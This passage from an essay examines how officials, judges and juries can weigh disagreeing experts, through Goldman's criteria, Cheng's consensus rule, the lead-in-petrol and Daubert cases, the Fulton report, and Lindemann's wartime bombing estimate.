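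Later followers of a view may add very little support for it if they joined because of earlier ones. In what economists call an information cascade, people decide in turn, see what others have chosen, and copy them even when their own information favours a different choice. Coady uses research on cascades to explain what he thinks is true in Goldman's principle.

### Credentials and interests

The minister can look up where Reed and Shah trained and what posts they have held. Goldman treats a degree or professional licence as another form of agreement, because those who award it are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they take to be the basic facts. A credential is only as reliable as the judgement of the people who award it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the mental health professions had plenty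 of credentials but much less expertise than these suggested. Credentials do not help in the nurses' case, because both economists have good ones.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, and studies sponsored by drug companies only 5 per cent. The difference is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid for a study, though it doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may prefer to fund studies of their most promising drugs. If sponsorship sways researchers, an unfavourable report that a company paid for deserves particular attention.

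If the union had paid for Shah's forecast, the minister would have a reason for caution. She would also have to ask who pays Reed, and might find that both have something to gain. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because the other experts she might consult would have it too. Goldman suggests, for instance, that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders.

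### Track records

Goldman thinks that past success may be the best evidence a layperson can get. She can check an old prediction against events without knowing how the expert made it. Some successes are also very unlikely to be luck, such as a doctor finding the right medicine among tens of thousands or engineers landing a spacecraft on the moon. A few proven experts can also give her reason to trust many others, by training them or vouching for them.

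Accurate inflation forecasts are weaker evidence of expertise than moon landings, because a guess can easily come close. Suppose Reed has an 80 per cent chance of being right in any year and a rival has a 60 per cent chance, with each year independent of the others. Over ten years, the rival will do at least as well as Reed about 22 per cent of the time. Luck matters even more when the minister can choose from a long list. If forty forecasters each had an even chance of being right every year, about one of them would probably be right five years running, and the minister would be most tempted to hire that forecaster.

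A record is also useful only if the past questions resemble the present one. Reed may have earned his record in a decade when households expected stable prices, and Shah argues that they no longer do. To decide whether those years are a good guide to the next one, the minister has to take a view on the point Reed and Shah dispute. She also may not be able to obtain a record. Goldman admits that a juror cannot look up the past performance of rival expert witnesses.

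Levy makes this kind of objection to all five of Goldman's sources. He accepts that people use them and that they are the right things to look for in an expert. But he argues that an outsider could not use them to settle a real dispute without the expertise they are supposed to replace.

### Citizens and the climate

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is much more hopeful. She argues that policies that rest on complex science can be democratically legitimate even when ordinary citizens cannot assess the science, provided they can reliably recognise a consensus of trustworthy experts. On her account, citizens judge each speaker's expertise in the relevant field, honesty, and what she calls epistemic responsibility, which includes answering critics' arguments. They then check whether the people who meet these criteria agree.

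Her example is the claim that human activity is warming the climate. She argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily apply the criteria to it. She cites a US Senate minority report that lists more than 700 scientists as dissenters. A reader who could not follow a climate model could still look up how many of those scientists had published climate research.

Yet surveys found a gap between the scientific consensus and public opinion in the United States. Anderson explores several causes and suggests that reforms to the culture of political discussion might help. Levy's explanation is that people who reject the consensus can also name apparent experts who agree with them, and if they admit to being outnumbered, they can say that the majority suffers from groupthink. Counting citations would not refute that charge, because a field that unfairly ignored its critics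 would not cite them either. The gap fits both accounts, since it could arise because few people try the criteria or because people on each side apply them and reach opposite answers.

### A different question for the jury

In 1901 the American judge Learned Hand pointed out that a jury needs experts because it lacks their knowledge, yet has to choose between experts who contradict each other. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng (2022) proposes that a jury decide whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, for example, rather than whether the drug does cause it. If the community does believe it, the jury would treat the fact as established.

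Cheng thinks that the *Daubert* decision has encouraged judges to act as amateur scientists. In one case Richard Posner, a judge and former law professor, upheld the exclusion of testimony that a nicotine patch had contributed to a heart attack. The witness, Harry Fozzard, was a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago. Cheng finds it bizarre that a lawyer should correct a cardiologist on a medical question. Posner's complaint that Fozzard had not dealt with other possible causes seems fair, since a generalist can notice that omission. But Posner also said it was clear that wearing a patch for three days would have no significant long-run effect on coronary disease, and judging that requires some knowledge of cardiology.

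Under Cheng's rule the parties would still call their own experts, who would testify about what their field believes. A field has a consensus, in his sense, when reasonable experts, including those who disagree with a position, accept that it represents their community's view. Unanimity isn't required, but a bare majority isn't enough. Jurors could look for a consensus in reports from national academies or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and in systematic reviews of medical research. They would defer only on facts. If the field believed that a chemical causes cancer, jurors would accept that, but they would decide for themselves whether the manufacturer was negligent.

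Cheng points out that the law already does something similar. In malpractice cases, juries have traditionally asked whether a doctor followed the accepted practice of the profession. In a 1974 glaucoma case, the Supreme Court of Washington state departed from this and tried to change how doctors screened people under 40. Later research found that the tests produced many false positives and raised costs without a matching reduction in disease. Juries have also overruled specialists, as when one found that Charlie Chaplin was the father of a child although blood tests had ruled him out. These cases show that outsiders can do harm by overruling a field, but Cheng picked them to support his proposal, and they don't show how often this happens.

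The minister could adopt Cheng's question without a change in the law. She would ask her advisers what economists in general believe about inflation and wages, and treat Reed and Shah as witnesses to that general belief.

### Where the consensus gives out

Economists may not agree on the point that divides Reed and Shah. If they don't, Anderson's criteria would not tell the minister which of them to believe, although she would at least learn that anyone who claims certainty is claiming more than the field can support. Cheng thinks a court can do little better than toss a coin when experts are divided. He would return the question to the jury, which should preferably choose an existing school of thought rather than invent its own theory.

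This seems too pessimistic for a minister, who can act on probabilities, whereas a court has to find a fact proved or not proved. If seven in ten independent economists side with Reed, there is no consensus, but the minister still has a reason to think Reed is more likely to be right.

A consensus can also be wrong because the people who share it have never tested their methods properly, or make their living from them. For many years courts relied on specialists who claimed to identify people from handwriting or bite marks. In 1989 two law professors and a psychologist, Michael Risinger, Mark Denbeaux and Michael Saks, published a well-known criticism of handwriting identification. Cheng accepts that under his rule courts would have kept deferring to the examiners until the wider scientific community was openly divided. It certainly was by 2009, when the National Research Council published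 a critical report on forensic science.

Cheng gives several reasons for accepting this drawback. Courts that were free to reject handwriting evidence mostly failed to do so. Outsiders are also bad at telling a neglected discoverer from a crank. Doctors dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and the two later won a Nobel Prize for it, but most ideas that a field dismisses turn out to be wrong. Cheng also resists letting courts make exceptions when a consensus looks obviously bad. He cites research on predicting who will be dangerous, in which a simple statistical rule became less accurate when clinicians could overrule it in special cases.

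The comparison with clinicians is weak, because researchers had measured how accurate the statistical rule was, while critics complained that much of forensic science lacked this kind of evidence. Anderson's criteria might do a little better, since a citizen who applies them can ask whether the examiners have answered their critics. But honest examiners who believed in their methods could still pass much of the test. And if an official may discount the agreement of handwriting examiners because they share an interest, she can discount the agreement of climate scientists for the same reason. To know that this is fair to the examiners but unfair to the climate scientists, she needs to know something about the quality of the evidence in each field.

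The same case raises the question of who counts as an expert. The critics of 1989 were not handwriting examiners. Examiners had a firm consensus in favour of the method, but if the relevant community also includes scientists who study how accurately people make such judgements, the consensus may have broken down much earlier. Cheng says courts would have to resolve such disputes case by case. But the choice of community can decide the result, and before the jury could defer to experts, it would need some idea of who understands handwriting identification. Anderson's reader faces a milder version of this problem with the 700 dissenters, because she has to decide whether a physicist or a weather forecaster is an expert on the climate.

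### Trust that extends trust

Levy concludes that philosophers should give up trying to solve the problem of choosing between experts. He argues that using the tests as Goldman intended leads laypeople into something like "epistemic trespassing", in which experts make confident judgements about fields outside their own. In practice people use the tests to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. If the minister relies on a good scientific adviser, she can ask which economists the adviser respects, look at whom those economists cite, and end up well informed. If she starts from a crank, the same steps will lead her to other cranks. The tests therefore help least when she has no idea whom to trust or already trusts the wrong people. Levy would rather promote better trust in the first place.

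His argument is strong for tests that depend on other people's opinions, such as credentials and agreement, but seems weaker for track records. To compare Reed's old forecasts with what happened, the minister has to trust the official inflation figures. Reed's critics probably trust them too, so the comparison can sometimes settle a disagreement between people who trust different economists. Goldman also claimed less than Levy's criticism might suggest. He described laypeople's situation as often daunting, and said only that they can sometimes have good reasons for preferring one expert over another.

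A minister usually inherits a chief scientific adviser, a department and a set of committees, and most of what she believes about Reed and Shah will come through them. Whether she trusts the right economist depends a good deal on how those advisers got their posts and whether they listened to people who disagreed with them.

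## The view that officials should judge the procedure

Suppose the minister stops trying to work out whether Reed or Shah is right about inflation, or which of them is the better economist. She can still ask how they arrived at their forecasts. Did Shah pick a model before or after seeing what it predicted? Did other forecasters see the data, and did Shah answer their objections? On the procedural view, a non-specialist should ask questions like these and let people in the field judge whether the conclusion is correct.

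Most facts about procedure are exoteric, in Goldman's sense. The minister can tell from dates and letters whether a critic got a reply, even if she cannot follow the criticism. Good procedure should also reduce mistakes, because people who know that a rival will read their work have a reason to check it first.

American judges have left the best record of this view, because they must publish their reasons, and those who disagree usually publish theirs too.

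### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to stop engines from knocking. In 1970 Congress allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Lead is poisonous at high doses, and about 90 per cent of the lead in the air came from vehicles. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint, so it was hard to tell how much harm leaded petrol did. The agency proposed a limit in 1972 and revised its case after heavy criticism. In November 1973 it ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol to half a gram per gallon over five years.

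Refiners and additive makers challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A panel of three judges threw it out in 1974. All nine judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, went through the studies one by one. In one, prisoners volunteered to live in a closed chamber. Some breathed air with 10.9 micrograms of lead per cubic metre for 23 hours a day, and in 18 weeks the lead in their blood rose from about 20 to 37 micrograms per 100 grams. It hardly changed in a control group who ate the same food and breathed cleaner air. The companies objected that the volunteers had not passed 40, the warning level. Wright replied that they were complaining that the researchers had stopped before poisoning anyone. He could see the flaw in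 the objection without knowing toxicology, because the agency was worried about a lifetime of exposure and the experiment had lasted 18 weeks.

Three of the dissenting judges read the same evidence and concluded that it could support only speculation.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

David Bazelon, the chief judge, voted with Wright but did not want judges to weigh the toxicological evidence. He thought that judges with opposing views would each produce plausible but simplistic accounts of the data, and he called review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. He thought a court should make the agency follow a process that ends in a reasoned decision, which scientists and the public can then examine. The agency's record should show when each new piece of information arrived and when outsiders could comment on it. Bazelon did not rule out a court finding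 a scientific decision irrational, but he thought judges should be slower to do so the less they understood the science.

Harold Leventhal also voted with Wright, and wrote separately to answer Bazelon. He argued that Congress gives agencies wide powers on the understanding that courts will check how they use them. If a court lent its authority to a decision without examining its substance, he thought, the review would be a "charade" and worse than no review at all. Judges should learn enough background to follow the agency's reasoning, as they already did in patent cases, but they did not need to become experts. They should uphold a decision they disagreed with unless it was irrational or discriminatory. In his opinion, the 1974 panel erred by substituting its own scientific judgement for the agency's, not because the subject was too difficult for it.

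Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed less than their language suggests, because Bazelon wanted a reasoned decision, and a judge cannot recognise one without some grasp of the reasons. Suppose a company objects that a study ignored the lead in people's food, and the agency replies that its laboratory was clean. A judge who checks only that the agency replied would be satisfied. To notice that the reply does not answer the objection, she has to do a little of what Leventhal recommended. But Leventhal's advice is hard to follow safely, because a judge who has learned a little toxicology may think she knows enough when she does not, as the panel of 1974 presumably did.

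### What the Supreme Court changed

Bazelon had also overturned a rule about the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, because the regulator had not allowed enough challenge to its evidence on radioactive waste. The Supreme Court reversed him in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), holding that, except in very rare circumstances, courts may not require an agency to follow procedures that Congress has not prescribed, such as cross-examination. The Court left open how closely judges should examine technical findings, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the evidence supported the rule. Agencies still had to disclose the data behind a rule and answer significant comments, duties that an article from the D.C. Bar, Washington's association of lawyers, credits mainly to Leventhal.

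The nuclear rule returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas* (1983). For licensing purposes, the regulator had assumed that permanent storage would let no significant radiation escape from certain wastes. The Court upheld the assumption. It said judges must generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise, at the frontiers of science. They still had to check that the agency had considered the uncertainties and given a rational explanation. Less than a month later, the Court rejected the road safety regulator's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the regulator had not explained why it did not simply require airbags.

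For forty years, under the *Chevron* decision, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view. The ruling did not end deference to agencies' findings of fact.

In the lead case, Wright's majority gave "great deference" to the agency's view that "will endanger" covers a significant risk of harm as well as proven harm. A court would now have to decide for itself what the phrase means. It would still ask only whether the agency had a rational basis for finding that lead from exhausts presents such a risk. But meaning and fact are not always easy to separate. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on biological medicines.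 That question is about what a statute means, but a judge could hardly answer it well without a biochemist's help.

### Daubert's four questions

A judge who reviews a regulator can rely to some extent on the regulator's expertise. In an ordinary trial, the only experts are those the parties have hired, and the judge must decide whether the jury may hear them. Under the general acceptance test of 1923, the judge could leave that question to the expert's field. *Admitting Doubt* (2010), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how *Daubert* returned the question to the judge.

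The case concerned two children with serious birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* recounts that the lower courts ruled for the manufacturer because the families' scientific evidence was not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that general acceptance was no longer the test. Instead, the trial judge should ask whether the expert's method is scientifically valid, and focus on that rather than on the conclusion. This is again the procedural view, but the procedure being judged is now the scientist's own. The Court suggested four factors, which can be illustrated with the early lie detector from the 1923 case, a machine that measured blood pressure.

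The first factor is whether anyone can test the claim, and whether anyone has. The Court borrowed this from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. The claim that blood pressure rises when people lie is falsifiable, since researchers can ask volunteers to lie in some answers and compare the readings. But if the examiner adds that the machine works unless the subject is "resisting", and he can identify resistance only after the machine has made a mistake, then no result could show his claim to be false.

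A judge can also easily look up whether the work was peer reviewed and published. Both steps give other specialists a chance to find mistakes. But journals publish some bad work, and good work on a new question may not have reached them yet.

The third factor is the method's known or potential rate of error, along with any standards that govern its use. An error rate is easy to misread. Suppose the lie detector flags 80 of every 100 liars and wrongly flags 10 of every 100 truthful people. If one witness in ten lies, then among 1,000 witnesses it will flag 80 of the 100 liars and 90 of the 900 who are truthful, so more than half of the 170 people it flags are telling the truth. A judge told only that the machine wrongly flags 10 per cent of truthful people might well suppose that a flagged witness is 90 per cent likely to be lying.

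The fourth factor is general acceptance, to which Cheng's consensus rule would give back much of its old importance.

The Court said the four factors were not a definitive checklist. Jasanoff (2007) writes in *Representation and Re-Presentation in Litigation Science* that judges have often used them as one anyway. She also doubts that any list taken from outside a dispute can separate good science from bad, because scientists work out which methods to trust partly by arguing over particular cases. Often nobody has studied the disputed question before the lawsuit, so the judge has no settled method to look up.

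Two later decisions widened the judge's task. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) describes *Joiner* (1997), in which an electrician blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on mouse studies. The Supreme Court held that a judge may examine an expert's conclusions as well as his methods, so she can ask whether mouse studies support a claim about an electrician. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Court extended *Daubert* to engineers and other technical witnesses.

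*Daubert* interpreted Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert to have sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably. Some judges had left it to the jury to decide whether the facts were sufficient and the methods reliably applied, and had let doubtful testimony through. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 expressly requires the party offering the expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every condition. It also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method, which is meant to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support. The drafters described most of this as a clarification, but in practice judges must now make more of the technical judgements that Bazelon thought they should avoid.

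### What judges made of the test

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges to find out whether they could apply the four factors. The researchers sampled judges at random, in proportion to the number in each group, and 71 per cent of those they approached agreed to a telephone interview. They asked each judge whether each factor was useful and how the judge would apply it, then assessed whether the answer showed that the judge understood the scientific idea.

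| | Falsifiability | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Called it useful | 88% | 91% |
| Clearly understood it | 5% | 4% |
| Clearly misunderstood it | 35% | 10% |

The figures for usefulness and misunderstanding come from Dillon, who reports that 6 per cent of the judges clearly understood falsifiability. One judge said he would want to know "if the evidence was falsified", as though the question were about fraud. Another would have counted the mistakes made. The judges could ask the interviewer to define a term, but only 16 per cent asked for a definition of falsifiability, and only one judge asked for a definition of error rate.

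Most of the answers about falsifiability were too vague to show whether the judges understood it, so the survey does not establish that 95 per cent of them misunderstood it. A judge who explains an idea badly on the telephone may also do better with briefs from both sides and a week to read them, and the survey is a quarter of a century old. But the judges' failure to ask for definitions is worrying, because *Daubert* depends on judges knowing when they need help.

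Judges may not rely much on the factors anyway. Dillon reports a study of 693 criminal appeals in which the four factors seemed to influence decisions less than older considerations such as the expert's qualifications. In another study, of 399 civil rulings, judges excluded more experts in the four years after *Daubert*, but fewer after that. Cheng and Albert Yoon found that it made almost no difference whether a state used the old test or the new one. However, lawyers challenged experts more often after 1993. *Daubert* may therefore have helped mainly by making people worry about bad science, regardless of how well they understood falsifiability.

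A judge must rule on expert evidence even if she admits that she lacks the knowledge to assess it. One trial judge refused to exclude an expert because, he said, he did not have the scientific knowledge to rule. An appeals court held that the judge had abused his discretion.

### Brewer's coin

The legal scholar Brewer argues that a judge's inability to understand expert evidence threatens the legitimacy of a verdict even when the verdict is right. Dillon illustrates the argument with a court that tosses a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red or green. The court would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdict, because it had no grounds for it. For Brewer, a judge who chooses between two experts without understanding either is in much the same position.

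Brewer thinks a non-expert choosing between experts could look for contradictions and other obvious failures of logic, but would notice only a small share of them. He does not think that demeanour or evenly matched credentials would help either. He concludes that when sincere experts with similar credentials disagree, a non-expert will on average do no better than by tossing a coin. The American Constitution promises people due process of law before a court takes their liberty or property, and Brewer argues that this should include a non-arbitrary way of finding scientific facts, which he calls "intellectual due process". He would therefore give the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific training.

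One reply, which Hans (2025) makes in *Juries Judging Science*, is that judges and juries need only understand expert testimony well enough to apply it to the facts. She cites Richard Lempert's account of a trade secrets case whose difficult chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. Lempert nevertheless thought that all but one of them favoured a sensible verdict, because a fair outcome did not depend on a chemist's understanding of the evidence. This reply works for some cases, but not for one that depends entirely on whether a drug causes birth defects.

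A better reply is that a court only has to decide whether one side has proved its case, not which expert is right. If the evidence on Bendectin leaves the judge unable to prefer either expert, the families lose, because they had to prove that the drug did the damage. Both sides knew this rule before the trial, and it does not depend on luck or a witness's manner. Similarly, in the lead case, Wright only had to decide whether the agency had a rational basis for its answer about how much lead a child can safely breathe. That is easier than deciding the safe level himself.

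This reply shows that a judge can make a principled decision without knowing the scientific answer, but it doesn't make the decision accurate. If judges cannot recognise good evidence, anyone who has to prove something technical will tend to lose, including people whom a drug really has injured. The judge also has to realise that she is undecided, because she will not think of the burden of proof if a smooth witness has convinced her.

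The minister cannot rely on a burden of proof, because she must offer the nurses something. But her department could adopt a rule in advance, for instance that pay offers use the official inflation forecast unless someone gives a good written reason to depart from it. She could then reject Shah's forecast without pretending to have refuted it.

### What the record reveals

The dispute over lead shows how much a reader can learn from the papers without judging the science. The EPA published three documents on the health effects of lead. Other departments attacked the first two. An official at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health complained that the second relied in significant part on unpublished work and attributed one claim to unnamed clinicians. The EPA issued the third document on the same day as the final rule, without a formal comment period. Judge Malcolm Wilkey,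 dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, pointed out that none of the government's other scientists had commented on it.

Merlin DuVal, the assistant secretary for health, also wrote in a letter that the agency had already made its decision on grounds other than health, and that its staff now wished to explore whether a danger to health "could be invoked" to put the decision into effect sooner. If that was accurate, the staff had started with the conclusion and looked for a reason, a flaw that a lawyer can recognize as easily as a toxicologist can.

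But these faults did not show that the agency was wrong about lead. A procedural fault is a good reason to re-examine a conclusion, but only weak evidence that the conclusion is false. The majority found that the companies had known about many of the new studies and commented on them. Bazelon said he would ordinarily have sent such a muddled record back, but he let it pass partly because the court itself had given the agency only 30 days to decide. Later research found that lead harms children at much lower levels than those that worried the agency in 1973, so another round of comments would have delayed a rule that turned out to be well founded.

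A clean record can mislead in the opposite direction. Officials who know what judges look for can assemble a complete file to support a decision they have already made, and without a letter like DuVal's nobody may notice. Raising an objection also takes knowledge and money. Jasanoff recalls that American prosecutors used DNA evidence in hundreds of cases, and called it nearly infallible, before a defendant mounted a substantial challenge. Experts for the two sides then conferred and found major flaws in how the laboratory had produced the evidence. In the earlier cases, a judge who looked for unanswered objections would usually have found none.

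Checking the procedure is also a poor way to find mistakes inside a technical step. Suppose Reed publishes his model, invites comments and answers every one. Neither he nor his critics notice that the statistics office changed its definition of unemployment halfway through the period his data cover, so part of the recorded fall in unemployment comes only from the new definition. The minister could check every date and letter in the file and find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, somebody would have to examine the model and know what the numbers should look like.

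## The view that government needs its own specialists

An economist on the minister's staff might find the mistake in Reed's model in ten minutes, because people who use the unemployment figures every week remember when the definition changed. On this view, the minister can still question memos and compare track records, but she also needs staff who know the subject and don't work for Reed, Shah or the union. For the same reason, some governments have set up their own institutes to test advanced AI systems.

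Few people who hold this view want economists to set nurses' pay. They disagree more about how much generalists need to know and how much authority specialists should have.

### Fulton's case against the amateur

In 1966 Harold Wilson's government asked a committee under Lord Fulton to examine the structure, recruitment and training of the civil service. The committee found six main defects and put the "philosophy of the amateur" first. Senior administrators rarely stayed in a job for more than two or three years, and the next job was often in an unrelated field. An official in the education department might move from a branch dealing with teachers to one handling accounts, then to one planning school buildings.

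The Fulton Committee wrote in *The Tasks of the Modern Civil Service*, a chapter of the same report, that these officials often had to give advice on subjects they did not sufficiently understand. The committee thought this led to bad policy and also kept officials from forming useful contacts with outside experts. An official new to a field doesn't know which experts to consult.

The specialists were badly placed as well. Scientists and engineers worked in separate hierarchies, while a parallel group of administrators controlled policy and money. The government employed only 309 accountants and excluded them from financial control. It had 19 economists in 1963 and 106 in 1967. A member of the group that studied civil servants' work for the committee later recalled in the New Statesman that people called this arrangement "the expert on tap, but not on top". He also recalled that administrators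 were moved every two years on the grounds that knowing too much would cloud their judgement.

That reason has some merit, since an official who has spent twenty years on nuclear power may find it hard to ask whether the country needs it. But a department can deal with this by having a newcomer question the experienced official, without making everyone a newcomer.

The committee wanted specialists to carry more responsibility, learn management and be able to reach the top posts. It wanted administrators to specialise too, at least early in their careers. One group would learn economics, finance and statistics, and the other would study social questions such as housing, education and crime. Departments would need both kinds, so a health department would have some economic administrators to work on matters like nurses' pay.

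The economic administrators would not replace economists. They would spend their time on negotiations, existing schemes and explanations for Parliament, and would never know as much economics as a professional. An economist who took over that work would soon fall behind in economics. The committee therefore wanted administrators who knew enough about a subject to work well with its specialists.

### What the government adopted

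In November 1968 a minister reminded the Commons that the government had accepted three major recommendations on the day the report came out (Hansard, 1968). It had agreed to create a Civil Service Department to take over staff management from the Treasury, to found a Civil Service College, and to abolish the rigid classes that decided which jobs an official could hold. The department opened within months and the college in 1970.

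Progress then slowed. The government merged the main administrative and clerical classes in 1971, but extended a common grading system only to the most senior posts. It rejected a proposal to favour recruits with relevant degrees, and it never divided administrators into economic and social groups. The Civil Service Department closed in 1981. Apart from the college's courses, the government mostly adopted the organisational changes and left out those that would have taught generalists more about their subjects.

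Many critics disliked the tone of the Fulton Committee's report more than its proposals. Lord Simey, a member of the committee, entered a formal reservation about the opening chapter. When the House of Lords debated the report, one peer thought most of the recommendations were right but the tone was wrong. At least five former permanent secretaries, who had run government departments, were waiting to speak after him.

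Defenders of the administrators also had a substantive argument, that the so-called amateurs were very good at a different job. They knew how to get a bill through Parliament, what a minister needed to hear before a debate, and how to settle a quarrel between two departments. The committee had accepted that frequent moves taught people to run the government machine, but said this was not enough. The committee seems to have had the stronger argument, as the case of Hopkins suggests.

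A harder objection is that if the minister can't judge Reed, she can't judge an in-house economist either. She does have an advantage with her own economist, because she sees his work month after month, on many questions, and can find out later how some of it turned out. But he may want a promotion, and after a few years he will know what she likes to hear, which could bias his advice.

### Knowing enough to question a specialist

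How much economics would the minister or her policy official need? The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed a scale of expertise in a 2002 paper and developed it in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Thomas and Buckmaster also use the scale's levels in their guide. The scale might apply to Reed's forecast as follows.

| Level | How the official acquires it | What she can do with Reed's forecast |
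|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Reads a one-line explanation | Repeat that low unemployment pushes up wages |
| Popular understanding | Reads newspapers and popular books | Follow the general argument |
| Primary source knowledge | Reads the research papers | Quote studies for and against it |
| Interactional expertise | Spends years talking with forecasters | Ask why he left something out, and recognise a weak answer |
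| Contributory expertise | Trains and works as a forecaster | Produce a rival forecast |

Primary source knowledge is the level most likely to mislead, because it feels like expertise. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa cited scientific papers on the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk that a mother will pass HIV to her child. The papers existed, but specialists had already weighed those dangers and judged the drug worth using. A reader who had only the papers could not easily tell which ones specialists still took seriously, because people learn that mainly by talking to researchers.

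Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language and disputes without the ability to do its research. Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves but had never done their work. He and one of these physicists answered the same seven questions about the field, and nine other researchers tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven of the nine could not decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

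If Collins and Evans are right, an official can question specialists without being able to do their work, such as building a model. She does have to know which assumptions people in the field argue about, and notice when an answer avoids the question.

The test supports only part of this. It had only nine judges, and sounding like a physicist is easier than telling which of two physicists is right about something new. Collins also needed many years to become fluent. An official who changes jobs every two years will probably stay at the level of popular understanding, or read some papers and mistake that for deeper understanding.

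### The policy profession and its turnover

Many senior people in British government now accept much of Fulton's complaint. Grama and Thomas's *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome* describes a discussion at the Institute for Government, a London think tank, with Tamara Finkelstein, who headed the civil service's policy profession (the officials who prepare policy for ministers). The speakers agreed that the old idea of the generalist was no longer useful.

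They kept part of it, though. Patrick Vallance, the science minister and a former government chief scientific adviser, said that policy work is a specialism in its own right. Aaron Maniam, of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, said that Singapore's senior administrators are "specialists in the business of government". Fulton's critics had said the same in 1968, but these speakers wanted officials to learn the skills through proper training, not just on the job.

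Knowledge of a subject is harder to provide because officials keep changing posts. Turnover is highest at senior levels, and Finkelstein said it stops officials there from getting to know their subject and the experts in it. Singapore lengthened the postings of its top officials, and Maniam reported that the outside groups who deal with them loved the change. The speakers still saw some value in moving officials between posts, because it gives them a wider view and makes them less likely to defend their own department's interests. Grama and Thomas add that officials now also need subject knowledge to check what AI language models write for them.

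The case against rapid turnover still rests largely on the testimony of experienced people. It would be stronger if somebody had compared the decisions of officials who stayed in their posts with those of officials who moved. But Collins and Evans's argument also supports it, because people need to spend time in a field to become fluent in it.

### Churchill's scientific adviser

A minister who takes all this advice might appoint one brilliant specialist and trust him completely. Winston Churchill came close to doing so with Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and old friend who became Lord Cherwell in 1941. Lindemann ran the prime minister's small statistical section and was good at reducing a technical subject to a page that Churchill would read.

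On 30 March 1942 he sent Churchill a short paper on bombing German cities. Its calculation ran roughly as follows:

- Raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns showed that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless.
- A bomber would fly about 14 missions in its life and carry three tons each time, so it would drop about 40 tons.
- Factories would produce about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943, which could drop 400,000 tons between them.
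- If half of this fell on built-up areas, it would make between 20 and 40 million people homeless.

About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Lindemann concluded that most of them would lose their homes, and that there seemed little doubt this would break the spirit of the people.

Churchill could follow every step, and the arithmetic is correct. Henry Tizard, a chemist who had chaired the committee that helped bring radar into Britain's air defences, objected to the figures behind it. He expected about 7,000 bombers and thought only a quarter of the bombs would hit built-up areas. Those two changes reduce the bombs falling on the towns from 200,000 tons to 70,000, and the number of people made homeless to between 7 and 14 million.

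There was good evidence for doubting the bombers' aim. In August 1941 a civil servant named Butt had studied more than 600 photographs taken from bombers at night. Of the crews who reported attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Lindemann could reply that crews were getting new radio navigation aids, which should improve their aim, but nobody yet knew by how much.

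Patrick Blackett, a physicist who directed operational research for the Admiralty, also thought the estimate far too high. He later said the main mistake was that Lindemann had counted all the bombs the new aircraft would ever drop as though they could drop them by mid-1943. A bomber that left the factory in May 1943 could not fly 14 missions by June. An attentive lawyer could have noticed this, but she would have needed Butt's photographs to know how many bombs would miss, and she would have needed someone to tell her that the photographs existed.

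The last step in Lindemann's argument, that losing their homes would break people's morale, had the weakest support. He cited signs of strain in Hull. He had obtained early figures from a government survey of the raids on Hull and Birmingham, which Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal were then finishing. Their report, completed about a week after his paper, found no evidence that morale had broken down in either town.

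After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless, about a third of the number Lindemann had predicted. Yet the Allies had dropped some 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe, many times the weight he had assumed. This comparison somewhat overstates his error, because much of that tonnage fell outside Germany or on railways, oil plants and armies. The survey also found that Germans lost confidence in victory and in their leaders but kept working efficiently as long as they had the means.

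### Where historians correct Snow

Most people know this dispute from C. P. Snow, a novelist and former scientific civil servant, who described it in lectures at Harvard in 1960 and in his book *Science and Government* (1961). According to Snow, Tizard found Lindemann's estimate five times too high, Blackett found it six times too high, and the survey after the war found it ten times too high. He presented the affair as a warning against giving one scientist sole influence over non-scientists.

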